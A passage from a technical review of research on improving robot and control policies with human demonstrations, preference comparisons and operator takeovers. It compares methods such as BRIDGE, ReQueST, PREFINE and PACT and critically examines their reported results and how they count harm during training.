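| Ant | Walk a four-legged figure forward without flipping over | 100 | 30 |

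On all four, BRIDGE had lower total regret, averaged over 20 runs, than both the unchanged clone and a learner that used preferences alone. Its advantage over the preference-only learner depends partly on which policies each was allowed to consider.

StarMDP has 1,024 deterministic policies, so the researchers could check every one. Gridworld has about 150 billion, so they used the random sample mentioned earlier. Fewer than about 50 policies in that sample passed the filter. The preference-only learner received those policies plus enough random ones to bring the total to 1,000, so it had to search at least 20 times as many candidates to find much the same good ones.

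For Reacher and Ant, the researchers made candidate policies by adding random noise to the clone's neural network weights. A little noise gave near copies, some of which they expected to be better than the clone, and a lot of noise gave worse policies. BRIDGE kept the candidates whose average features lay within a chosen distance of the clone's. The preference-only learner searched the whole collection, so its candidates also came from the demonstrations. The experiment therefore tests the filter, and it probably understates how much demonstrations help a learner that would otherwise start from random networks.

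The collection also contained relatively few terrible policies. Macuglia and colleagues note that the vast majority of possible policies earn almost no reward, but argue that both learners could easily distinguish these from the rest, so including them would only slow the computation. Leaving most of them out is sensible for studying how quickly a learner finds the best candidate. But a learner has to try a bad policy at least once to see what it does, so the experiment also omits most of the harm that the filter could prevent.

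In each round on the continuous tasks, the learner compared its current best policy with a random other candidate ten times. The rule in the theorem instead picks the most uncertain pair, but it performed only slightly worse when tested on these tasks.

### What the plotted regret leaves out

The theorem's regret averages the losses of the two policies the learner tries in each round. The plots instead show the regret of the policy the learner currently rates highest. Suppose the expert is worth 10 and the learner compares a policy worth 10 with one worth 2. The loss for that round is 4 by the theorem's measure, but the plot shows zero if the learner rates the better policy highest. A learner could test a dangerous policy in every round and still have a flat regret curve, as long as it never rated that policy highest.

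The plots also omit the trials that took place before the first comparison. On Reacher and Ant, Macuglia and colleagues estimated each candidate's average features by running it 200 times in the simulator. BRIDGE needs these estimates to filter out policies that differ too much from the clone. Every 100 candidates required 20,000 episodes, many of them with policies that were then discarded. On a real robot, this filtering would be the riskiest part of the procedure, because it runs policies before ruling them out. A learned model of the dynamics could replace some of these trials, but the continuous version of BRIDGE didn't use one.

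Ant would have been a good task for measuring danger. The researchers chose it because a clone soon comes close to the expert's performance but still has a small chance of sudden catastrophic failure, which takes many more demonstrations to remove. Yet they report only reward, so we can't tell whether the preference comparisons reduced falls or merely made the figure walk faster. We also don't know how often BRIDGE and the preference-only learner fell while learning.

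By contrast, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) report failures directly in *PREFINE*. They start from an existing policy, generate alternative trajectories from it, and use preferences between those trajectories to make the policy safer. They found over 60% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures, and the policy kept its original performance on the task. This is better evidence that preferences can make a policy safer, though it seems to describe the policy after training, not the number of accidents during training.

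### The filter, its radius and the features

Macuglia and colleagues also measured how well demonstrations narrow the search. They varied the number of Gridworld demonstrations and replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table gives the average percentage of policies that remained after filtering.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
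| 10 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 92.4 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| 40 | 58.5 | 80.4 | 95.3 |
| 80 | 28.9 | 66.3 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 |

With clean demonstrations, using 100 times as much data reduced the percentage of policies that remain after filtering by a factor of 12.4. The researchers compare this to the 1/√n rate at which the theorem's radius shrinks, which would give a factor of 10. But the theorem doesn't predict the percentage of policies that remain, and the decline in the table isn't steady. Going from 20 to 80 demonstrations reduced the percentage by a factor of 3.2, while the 1/√n rate would give a factor of 2.

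Adding more noisy demonstrations eventually stops helping. Going from 80 to 1,000 demonstrations barely changed the percentage at 10% noise and raised it slightly at 20%. This may be because a policy trained on noisy demonstrations gives some probability to every action, so more candidates resemble it. A person who occasionally makes a careless move could therefore supply a thousand demonstrations and hardly narrow the search.

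The main Gridworld experiment must have used a smaller radius than this test. On Reacher, the researchers varied the radius. With a large radius, BRIDGE performed much like the preference-only learner. Shrinking the radius improved performance until the best candidates were excluded, after which regret rose again. Choosing the radius this way requires knowing the true reward, which a preference-based method is supposed to make unnecessary.

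More demonstrations also lowered BRIDGE's regret on Reacher. The researchers explain that BRIDGE quickly settles on the best policy in its candidate set, and that a better clone produces better candidates. The comparisons help it choose among noisy copies of the clone, but they don't add behavior that is missing from all of them.

The choice of features mattered a great deal. In the main experiments on Reacher and Ant, BRIDGE described each trajectory by its average state and action. Reacher's reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the arm's movements, neither of which is a weighted sum of those averages. For example, an arm that applies a torque of +1 and −1 on alternate steps has the same average action as an arm that applies no torque. A judge who dislikes jerky movement would see the difference, but BRIDGE could not represent it. Features based on the true reward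 made learning much faster, while describing a trajectory only by its last state worked worst.

Identifying the right features is much of the work of writing a reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes first learning a representation from recorded behavior without rewards, then using preferences to search within it and fine-tune the result. The representation encodes which states a policy is likely to visit later, and could in principle capture differences that an average hides. But the method uses only recorded data, so it doesn't gather new information about states missing from the recordings.

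According to an online summary of the conference version, Macuglia and colleagues added two more tests. BRIDGE did worse when the expert visited some of its states very rarely, as the theorem predicts, and errors in the judge's answers slowed learning and raised regret. The summary lists the same four tasks and the same measure of regret, but no count of falls or collisions.

### Starting from bad behavior

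Demonstrations show only good behavior, so the reward model has no examples of anything else. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, partly fill this gap with recordings of bad behavior. Their method, SDP, collects 50,000 steps from a random policy and labels each with the lowest reward the task allows. The reward model trains on these labels before the judge answers any questions.

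The labels are slightly wrong, since even random behavior sometimes earns a little reward. Muslimani and Taylor accept this error in exchange for the extra data. They require only that the true reward at each step be close to the minimum:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - r_{\min} < \epsilon$$

The learner can't check this condition because it doesn't know the true reward. Random actions are a reasonable choice for tasks such as walking or opening a drawer, where they rarely achieve anything. They would be a poor choice for driving on a wide empty road, where random steering may keep the car in its lane for a while, so the model would learn to give some good states a low reward.

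The agent also receives the bad data, then acts and learns for a short time before the first preference query. This changes its behavior, so the judge's first answers aren't spent on random actions that the reward model already rates as bad. An earlier approach, which gave mislabeled data only to the agent, didn't work when Muslimani and Taylor applied it to learning from human feedback, so the benefit seems to depend on training the reward model as well.

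The paper added SDP to four existing preference-based methods and tested each on nine simulated robot tasks, with a program as judge and the same number of queries with and without SDP. In 23 of the 36 cases, SDP significantly improved either final performance or learning speed. In the other 13 the difference wasn't significant, and SDP never made performance significantly worse. With only five runs per case, moderate harm could have gone unnoticed, but 23 improvements are far more than chance would produce. The paper also reports success with human judges in a 16-person study.

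SDP takes almost the opposite approach to the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, which marked the expert's clips as better than the clone's. Both methods train the reward model on examples the judge didn't label, but SDP's come from states that a careful expert would avoid. SDP therefore addresses more directly the reward model's lack of training data on states the demonstrations don't cover. But it doesn't start from a cloned policy, so it doesn't show how much bad data would add to good demonstrations.

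The comparison of query budgets also leaves out the difficulty of collecting the data. For a car that steers ten times a second, 50,000 steps would be 83 minutes of random steering, so the data would have to come from a simulator or from past accidents.

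## Experiments on finding blind spots and on the danger of exploring

Before a judge can correct a policy, someone has to find the states where it acts badly, and on a real car or robot that usually means visiting those states. Most experiments either look for the most useful questions to ask or try to make exploration less dangerous, but not both.

### Mapping likely blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who gave the example of the ambulance, tried to predict where blind spots of that kind are. Let s be a state as the agent sees it and π(s) the action it takes there. The function A(x, a) is 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real state x, and 0 otherwise. Then s is a blind spot if

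$$A(x, \pi(s)) = 1 \quad \text{for at least one real state } x \text{ that looks like } s$$

A single bad case is enough, such as one ambulance among many vans that look the same to the agent.

The labels come from an observer who can see the real state. If the observer watches the agent and interrupts a bad action, the state is certainly a blind spot. If the observer lets the agent carry on, the state may still be a blind spot, since the action may have been acceptable only because the vehicle was a van this time. Demonstrations are harder to interpret because they show only that the expert would have acted differently. Two drivers can safely pass a parked truck along different lines, so an agent that counted every difference as an error would raise many false alarms.

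To allow for these errors, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It averages the labels for each state, uses the averages to estimate how often labels are wrong, reweights the labels accordingly, and repeats until the estimates settle. They then trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) to predict the probability that an unvisited state is a blind spot. This can work only if blind spots correlate with something the agent observes. For example, if ambulances are larger than most vehicles, size can serve as a warning.

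They tested the method on two modified video games, with a program as the observer. In Catcher, a paddle catches falling fruit, but some fruit on the right half of the screen is bad and the agent can't tell which. The table gives F1 scores on states the observer never labeled. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and its maximum is 1. A strict observer accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only serious mistakes.

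| Source of labels | Strict observer | Lenient observer |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, agent's action compared with the expert's | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, differing actions judged afterwards | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, differences only | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections while the agent acts | 0.461 | 0.520 |

The lenient column matters more for safety. Demonstrations did badly there because an expert moves away from bad fruit early and never shows the states right beneath it, which the agent will reach. An observer who corrects the agent lets it come closer before stepping in. Labels from random states gave the best maps, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues concede that such labels are unrealistic outside a game. For example, nobody can place a car in thousands of random traffic situations and judge what it would do in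 each.

The agent can use the map to decide when to ask for help. In a version of FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly between pipes, flying high near certain copper pipes loses the agent 100 points, and the agent can't see what the pipes are made of. With a lenient observer, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. With a map learned from corrections, the agent asked 14% of the time and scored −125, closing 58% of the gap between those two scores. With a map learned from demonstrations whose differing actions were judged afterwards, it asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than the agent that never asked.

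These experiments show that human feedback can locate blind spots, but corrections worked best. A correction identifies an unacceptable action in a particular state, whereas a comparison only ranks two clips, and the better one may still be bad. Corrections also require the agent to act in the real environment, with someone ready to intervene.

### Choosing a pair by expected information

With comparisons, the learner has to decide which two clips to show. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed a way for robots to choose such queries in 2017, and Erdem Bıyık and colleagues later combined it with demonstrations, which supply the learner's initial beliefs about the reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the selection rule that Bıyık's group introduced. The learner draws M reward functions that fit the evidence so far. If pᵢ is the probability, under function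 i, that the judge prefers clip 1, the expected information from the answer is

$$I = h\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} h(p_i), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward function were known, because judges sometimes answer at random.

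Suppose the lane-keeping learner has two equally plausible reward functions, one that penalizes only distance beyond the line and one that penalizes only jerky steering.

| Clip 1 and clip 2 | p if distance matters | p if jerkiness matters | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp return to the lane, gentle drift onto the shoulder | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Two almost identical drives | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
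| Smooth return to the lane, jerky drift onto the shoulder | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the learner gives each possible answer a probability of one half. Only the answer in the first row is informative, because the two reward functions predict opposite answers there.

For neural networks, researchers often measure disagreement instead. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) train several reward models on the same answers and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's predictions from the average. When the models have equal weight, this measure equals I, so the first row again gives 0.53 bits.

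Both methods can miss a blind spot that all the reward models share. Suppose clip 1 shows a car passing smoothly within inches of a cyclist, and clip 2 shows it swerving to leave more room. If neither of two reward models accounts for cyclists, both may assign a probability of 0.9 to clip 1 being preferred. The expected information from comparing the clips is then zero, so the methods won't select this pair for comparison, even though almost any judge would prefer clip 2.

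### Evidence that targeted queries help

The results so far are mixed. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing Atari clips by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and choosing the most uncertain pair gave BRIDGE no advantage on its continuous tasks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *SPEAR*: the pairs a learner is most uncertain about may also be hard to judge. Their judge is a vision-language model, which can decline to answer when it finds no clear difference. They tested five such models on pairs of images from recordings of robot tasks. When the images were one to five frames apart, the models declined to answer 76% of the time, and only 62% of the answers they gave were right. At 11 to 20 frames apart, they still declined 67% of the time, but 97% of their answers were right.

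SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the judge will answer, and multiplies each pair's expected information by that probability. A pair with 0.5 bits of expected information and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.1, less than a pair with 0.2 bits and a 90% chance. Wu and colleagues compared four selection rules on a simulated task in which a robot arm opens a drawer. In this test, a program replaced the judge, with rates of abstention and error fitted to those of the five models.

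| Selection rule | Final success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0% | 15.9 |
| Expected information only | 21.0% | 19.0 |
| Chance of an answer only | 69.7% | 24.3 |
| Both | 80.7% | 13.2 |

With five runs per rule, the difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from asking questions that the judge could answer. In a separate test with a real vision-language model, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate, compared with 1,640 for a method that chose pairs at random. Counting only answered queries, the totals are 676 and 729. SPEAR's answered queries were only slightly more useful than the random method's, and nearly all the saving came from asking fewer queries that went unanswered.

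Merker and colleagues address a different problem, similar to the cyclist example. A learner that starts from demonstrations may be confident but wrong about whatever the demonstrator neglected. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to its distance from a person. The learner may infer that this distance hardly matters, and would then be unlikely to ask about it.

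The method sorts the features into three groups. It measures how much each feature varies in the demonstrations to find those the teacher neglected, and uses a language model to identify those irrelevant to the task. It then keeps the learned belief about the laptop, discards the belief about the person so that every weight is equally plausible, and sets the weight of an irrelevant object, such as an apple, close to zero. The ordinary information rule then favors questions about the person, because most of the uncertainty is now about that feature's weight.

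In two simulated environments, a program gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then answered the queries. Merker and colleagues scored each learner by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of neglected features, their method beat the standard one by 13.0% after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four comparisons. Learning was slower than with their full method when they aimed the queries at the neglected features without first correcting the belief. The starting belief therefore seems to matter more than the formula for choosing pairs.

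Twelve people then answered queries about the coffee task. Correcting the belief improved the learned reward, and so did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about. But the experimenters gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't test whether the system could have found them itself. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of explaining the robot's uncertainty peaked after a few queries and then declined, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to balance it against the others.

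This is the best evidence that targeted queries can find gaps left by demonstrations, but the gaps must involve features that someone has already listed. Merker's and Wu's experiments measure only how well the robot learned the task, not whether the queries uncovered dangerous behavior.

### Asking about imagined trajectories

Merker and colleagues rendered their queries in simulation because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm near people is unsafe. A safety filter would have prevented accidents, but the judge would have seen only acceptable behavior. They cite work showing that reward models trained only on acceptable behavior give too much reward to behavior that people reject.

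Reddy and colleagues avoid this conflict by showing the judge trajectories that never happened. Their method, ReQueST, starts by learning a model of the environment from recorded behavior. The model gives each possible trajectory τ a probability p(τ), which is high for realistic ones. ReQueST then searches for the query that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J measures how useful the query would be, and λ determines how realistic it has to be. With a λ of zero, the judge may see meaningless images, but a very large λ rules out the unusual situations that are worth asking about. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, each of which produces its own queries:

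- Disagreement among the reward models, to resolve uncertainty.
- High predicted reward, to expose bad behavior that the model wrongly rates as good.
- Low predicted reward, to check what the model considers unsafe.
- Distance from everything the judge has already labeled, to cover new ground.

Only the first depends on the models disagreeing. The second could find the close pass of the cyclist if the models all rated it excellent, and the fourth could find it just because it is new.

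In the main safety test, an agent moves around a two-dimensional space that contains unsafe states, and a program labels each imagined step as good, unsafe or neutral. The learned reward model recognized all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered one after training. Baselines adapted from earlier reward-learning methods recognized none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

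These figures do not account for the danger of collecting data for the environment model. Reddy and colleagues trained the model on random behavior, which in a real car would include driving off the road. They suggest that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random behavior.

### A direct count of unsafe events

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with data from people. The agent moves through a three-dimensional arena, using only camera images, and collects up to three apples. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe. In another, touching either of two blocks counts as unsafe. The distance between the blocks determines the agent's reward, so touching them represents tampering with its own reward signal.

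Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. The team used their 15,000 trajectories to train a network to predict future images from past images and actions. One contractor then spent ten hours scoring clips generated by the network, drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 came from a search for trajectories that the reward model rated very high or very low. The trained agent planned by simulating 128 random action sequences, executing the first half of the best one, and planning again.

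The baseline, R2D2, is a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm. It received the true reward, 1 point for each apple and −1 for each fall. In the arena without walls, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls than R2D2, and its agent collected two of the three apples on average. The contractors' own falls made up most of ReQueST's count, which would otherwise have been close to zero.

This comparison rightly includes the harm done while collecting data. But R2D2 had only a mild incentive to avoid falling, since the penalty for a fall was no larger than the reward for an apple. Rahtz and colleagues tried penalties of 5 and 10, but R2D2 failed to learn with them. They didn't compare ReQueST with an algorithm designed for safe exploration. The ReQueST agent also needed some hand-written reward, a bonus of 100 points when an apple it had approached suddenly disappeared.

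### Whether a model of safe behavior can show danger

A model trained only on safe behavior might be unable to predict the states that matter most. If no recording shows a fall, the model may predict that the ground continues past the edge, and the judge would then approve of walking over it.

Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every trajectory that contained an unsafe event. They retrained the environment model, collected new scores for the clips it generated, and retrained the reward models on those scores. The resulting agent was not significantly less safe than the original.

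This may be because the edge is visible from safe ground. The contractor was told to draw negative scores when the agent came close to the edge, so the reward model could learn to avoid the edge without ever seeing a fall. The same approach wouldn't work for black ice, which gives no visible warning. It also wouldn't teach the agent what to do after a fall, or a car how to steer back from the shoulder.

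The result also depended on broad exploration. Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors to explore the arena thoroughly, not just to collect apples, which probably brought many of the safe trajectories near the edge. Recordings of careful drivers who stay in the middle of the lane contain much less information about where the road ends. An engineer using this method with existing demonstrations would probably need to collect more data near the danger.

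### Fewer trials after the model is built

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) combines simulated trajectories with actual preference comparisons. Its method, MoP-RL, learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. While planning, it simulates many possible trajectories and asks the judge to compare the pairs expected to give the most information.

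MoP-RL can also use demonstrations. It trains a policy to imitate them, runs that policy inside the learned model with varying amounts of random noise, and assumes that trajectories with less noise are better. These automatic comparisons train the reward model before the judge answers any queries. Running a deliberately noisy policy on a real robot could be dangerous, but MoP-RL runs it only in the learned model.

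The baseline was PEBBLE, which learns from preference comparisons without a model of the environment. A program judged the pairs without error and skipped those that were too close. In the table, exploration means the trials each method ran before collecting any preferences.

| Task and method | Exploration trials | Later trials | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
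| Maze, MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze, MoP-RL with 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 1,018 | 100% success |
| Maze from images, PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Maze from images, MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Maze from images, MoP-RL with 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 69% success |
| Scratching an itch, PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward of −46 |
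| Scratching an itch, MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward of −27 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs significantly fewer interactions. That is true of the later trials, but its total was about three times PEBBLE's on the simple maze. On the itch-scratching task, its total was ten times PEBBLE's, though it achieved a better result. The image-based maze was the only task where MoP-RL did better with fewer trials overall.

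Liu and colleagues point out that several users can share one environment model, since only their preferences differ. On the simple maze, this would make MoP-RL more efficient than PEBBLE with at least four users, or at least six if PEBBLE could also reuse its exploration.

The number of trials is also a poor measure of danger. MoP-RL explored the simple maze with random actions. For the other tasks, it used a policy rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, and on a real assistive robot those states could include pressing hard on someone's arm. Liu and colleagues describe the method as safer but don't count harmful events.

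SPEAR's tests on a real robot have the same gap. The arm learned three tasks from scratch in 12,600 to 18,200 steps of about a second each, or three and a half to five hours of movement. Wu and colleagues report that the main danger was that the arm would push too hard on objects such as the drawer handle. They confined the arm to a safe area and added a small penalty when something blocked its movement, but they don't say how often it pushed too hard.

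### Making a policy safer without new trials

PREFINE, the method of Verma and colleagues, doesn't explore at all. It adjusts the existing policy using 100 safe recordings and 20 unsafe ones. For each state in a safe recording, it samples an action from the current policy and treats the recorded action as the better of the two. In unsafe recordings, it treats the recorded action as the worse one. If a⁺ is the better action and a⁻ the worse, training reduces

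$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \log\frac{\pi(a^{+} \mid s)}{\pi_{0}(a^{+} \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^{-} \mid s)}{\pi_{0}(a^{-} \mid s)} \right] \right)$$

Here π₀ is the original policy, σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength of the adjustment. The loss falls when the policy makes a⁺ more likely relative to a⁻ than π₀ does. A second term trains the policy to keep imitating the safe recordings. Without this term, the policy became safer but lost most of its reward.

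The assumed preferences are often wrong, because a sampled action may be as safe as the recorded one. Verma and colleagues measured the share that were wrong, which fell during training from about 70% to 62% on one task and from 54% to 38% on another. They rely on the imitation term to limit the damage from these errors.

The benchmark measures harm as a numerical cost for each trajectory, scaled so that a cost below 1 counts as safe. No person judged the trajectories. The table gives reward and cost for five of the twelve simulated tasks, and averages over all twelve.

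| Task | Original policy | Clone of the safe recordings | PREFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 0.93, cost 8.04 | 0.81, cost 4.23 | 0.93, cost 0.13 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.93, cost 9.81 | 0.65, cost 3.21 | 0.75, cost 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.95, cost 3.88 | 0.32, cost 0.97 | 0.41, cost 0.41 |
| CarRun | 0.99, cost 1.89 | 0.86, cost 0.11 | 0.93, cost 0.38 |
| CarCircle | 0.97, cost 4.58 | 0.77, cost 1.17 | 0.54, cost 1.23 |
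| Average of 12 tasks | 0.87, cost 5.65 | 0.57, cost 2.14 | 0.65, cost 0.36 |

PREFINE reduced the cost by at least 73% on every task, more than the 60% stated in the abstract. But the average reward fell by about a quarter, so the claim that it kept the original performance is too strong. The abstract also says that catastrophic failures fell, but the results contain no separate count of them.

The most relevant comparison for imitation is with cloning only the safe recordings, which produced a safe policy on 6 of the 12 tasks, while PREFINE did so on 11. Contrasting good actions with worse ones seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences, because PREFINE also started from a stronger policy and had the unsafe recordings.

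Those recordings came from training many policies for the benchmark, some of which behaved very unsafely. PREFINE therefore adds no risky interactions, but it depends on earlier ones.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) ask the judge which of two clips shows the task done better and, separately, whether each clip is safe. This avoids a weakness of ordinary comparisons, in which a judge may prefer a fast, slightly dangerous drive to a slow, safe one. With human feedback on simulated driving, their method produced a higher proportion of safe behavior than learning from preferences alone. Like PREFINE, it uses only recorded data, and they compared it only with other methods that do the same.

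### Harm compared with online reinforcement learning

Only Rahtz and colleagues count harm during training and compare it with the harm done by an online reinforcement learning agent. Their result supports the idea that human recordings and feedback can replace much of the dangerous trial and error. But the contractor drew reward curves instead of comparing clips, so the result doesn't show that preference comparisons reduce harm. A curve contains far more information than a choice between two clips, so comparisons might need many more hours of judging. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could label imagined trajectories, but their experiments used the three labels.

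The study also doesn't show how much the feedback contributed beyond the recordings. ReQueST had 160 hours of human exploration data, while R2D2 started with none. A closer test would train a policy to imitate the contractors' safe behavior, then improve one copy with preference comparisons and another with online reinforcement learning. Both copies would start out equally able to avoid the edge, so counting their later falls would show which kind of feedback was safer.

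## Robot trials with human judges

In trials on physical robots, the person judging the policy can often control the robot too. When the arm starts to go wrong, the operator takes over, moves it, and hands control back. Several recent methods treat each takeover as a preference comparison in which the operator's action is preferred to the robot's. The operator, rather than a query-selection rule, decides which states produce feedback. However, two of the main studies start with an almost untrained policy instead of one trained by imitation, so they show what a robot can learn from takeovers but not how well takeovers correct an imitation-trained policy.

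### How PACT turns a takeover into a preference

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in how reinforcement learning assigns credit when a human rescues a failing attempt. Suppose a robot arm drifts away from a slot, and the operator takes over and inserts the block. The only reward is a 1 at the end of the attempt. The critic, a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, passes that reward back to every earlier step, discounted by 2% per step. A bad action 20 steps before the success therefore gets a value of about 0.67, and the actor, the network that chooses actions, learns to drift again.

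Their method, PACT, corrects this in four steps:

1. **Find the bad stretch.** Before training, a progress model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, on the assumption that progress is steady. In a rescued attempt, the bad stretch begins where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It ends when progress resumes, or just before the takeover if it never does.
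2. **Record the preference.** At the first step of the takeover, PACT stores the operator's action and an action drawn from the policy in the same state, and marks the operator's as better.
3. **Correct the critic.** PACT checks whether the critic disagrees with the operator:

$$A = \max\left[ Q(s, a^{\text{robot}}) - Q(s, a^{\text{human}}),\; 0 \right]$$

It then lowers the critic's target values along the bad stretch, subtracting all of A at the end, 22% of A halfway through and 5% of A at the start.

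4. **Correct the actor.** An extra loss pulls the policy's average action ā toward the operator's action and pushes it away from the robot's:

$$\lVert \bar a - a^{\text{human}} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\lVert \bar a - a^{\text{robot}} \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

If the critic gives the robot's action a value of 0.7 and the operator's 0.5, A is 0.2, and the targets fall by 0.2 at the end of the stretch and by 0.01 at its start. If the critic already rates the operator's action higher, A is zero and the targets don't change, however bad the stretch was. The operator's preference covers only one pair of actions, and the progress model determines how far back the targets are lowered. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this model can go wrong on tasks where the arm has to back up before it can advance.

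The PACT trials used a six-jointed arm with two cameras. The baseline, HIL-SERL, used the same networks, the same number of demonstrations, and live takeovers, but not the preference steps. Human control is the share of robot steps that the operator performed.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
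| Press a toaster handle | 85.0% | 95.0% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Fit a block into a slot | 73.0% | 90.0% | 45.3% | 32.5% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick out a banana | 67.0% | 95.0% | 35.8% | 26.1% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55.0% | 70.0% | 54.9% | 36.6% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10.0% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

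Multiplying training time by the share of human control suggests that the operator drove the arm for about 24 minutes per task with PACT, compared with 40 with HIL-SERL. Much of the average improvement in success comes from the peg task. The mean gain is 24.5 percentage points across all five tasks, but 17.5 without that one. Liu and colleagues don't state how many evaluation trials they used to calculate each percentage.

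Both corrections seem to help. On the slot task, success after 30 minutes was 60% without the critic correction, 80% without the actor's extra loss and 90% with both. In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the later reward by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. An underestimate is arguably appropriate there, because the reward came only after the operator had stepped in.

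PACT doesn't begin with a clone. Its demonstrations supply half of every training batch, but the robot's first 100 steps are random.

### Weighing each takeover

PACT's extra actor loss has the same weight for every takeover, even after the robot has learned to do better than the operator did. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, let the weight vary. Whenever the operator overrides the robot, their method stores both the operator's action and the one the policy had proposed. A separate network, the gate, learns a weight β(s) between 0 and 1 for each state, and the policy learns to reduce

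$$\beta(s) \left( \lVert a - a^{\text{human}} \rVert - \lVert a - a^{\text{robot}} \rVert \right)$$

Here a is the action the policy would take now. In states where the operator took over, the gate's target is the logistic function of the critic's value for the operator's action minus its value for a. If the critic now values a as highly as the operator's action, the target is 0.5. Because the total reward is at most 1, the difference in value should stay roughly between −1 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. An old takeover therefore has less influence as the robot improves, but it always has some. A second loss pushes the gate toward zero in states the robot handled alone, so that the gate doesn't apply the operator's preference where nobody expressed one.

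A Franka robot arm had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a sandbag. Training began with a nearly random policy and a few successful demonstrations in the preference data. Mo and colleagues compared their method with five other ways of using takeovers. The table gives each policy's success rate, in percent, without an operator.

| Method | Use of takeovers | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
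| HG-DAgger | Imitates the corrections, without reinforcement learning | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the reinforcement learning data | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SILRI | Combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the operator | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| HACO | Learns values from them and ignores the task reward | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| PVP, modified | Uses them to adjust the critic only | 100 | 32 | 34 |
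| OHP-RL | Applies gated preferences to the policy | 100 | 70 | 68 |

Mo and colleagues don't report how many trials are behind each percentage, but every percentage is even, as one would expect from 50 trials. If the number was 50, OHP-RL led SILRI by one trial on the sandbag and by 12 on the ball.

Preferences alone were not enough. When the team removed the reinforcement learning loss for the policy, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. When they replaced the gate with a constant weight of 0.5, success was 76%. The gate's average weight was also close to 0.5, so its benefit came from weighting states differently.

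In a further test on the sandbag, the operator intervened less precisely, only moving the arm out of danger instead of guiding it toward the right path. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Moving away from danger is a poor action to copy, but a preference records only that it was better than what the robot was about to do.

### Applying one takeover to states ahead

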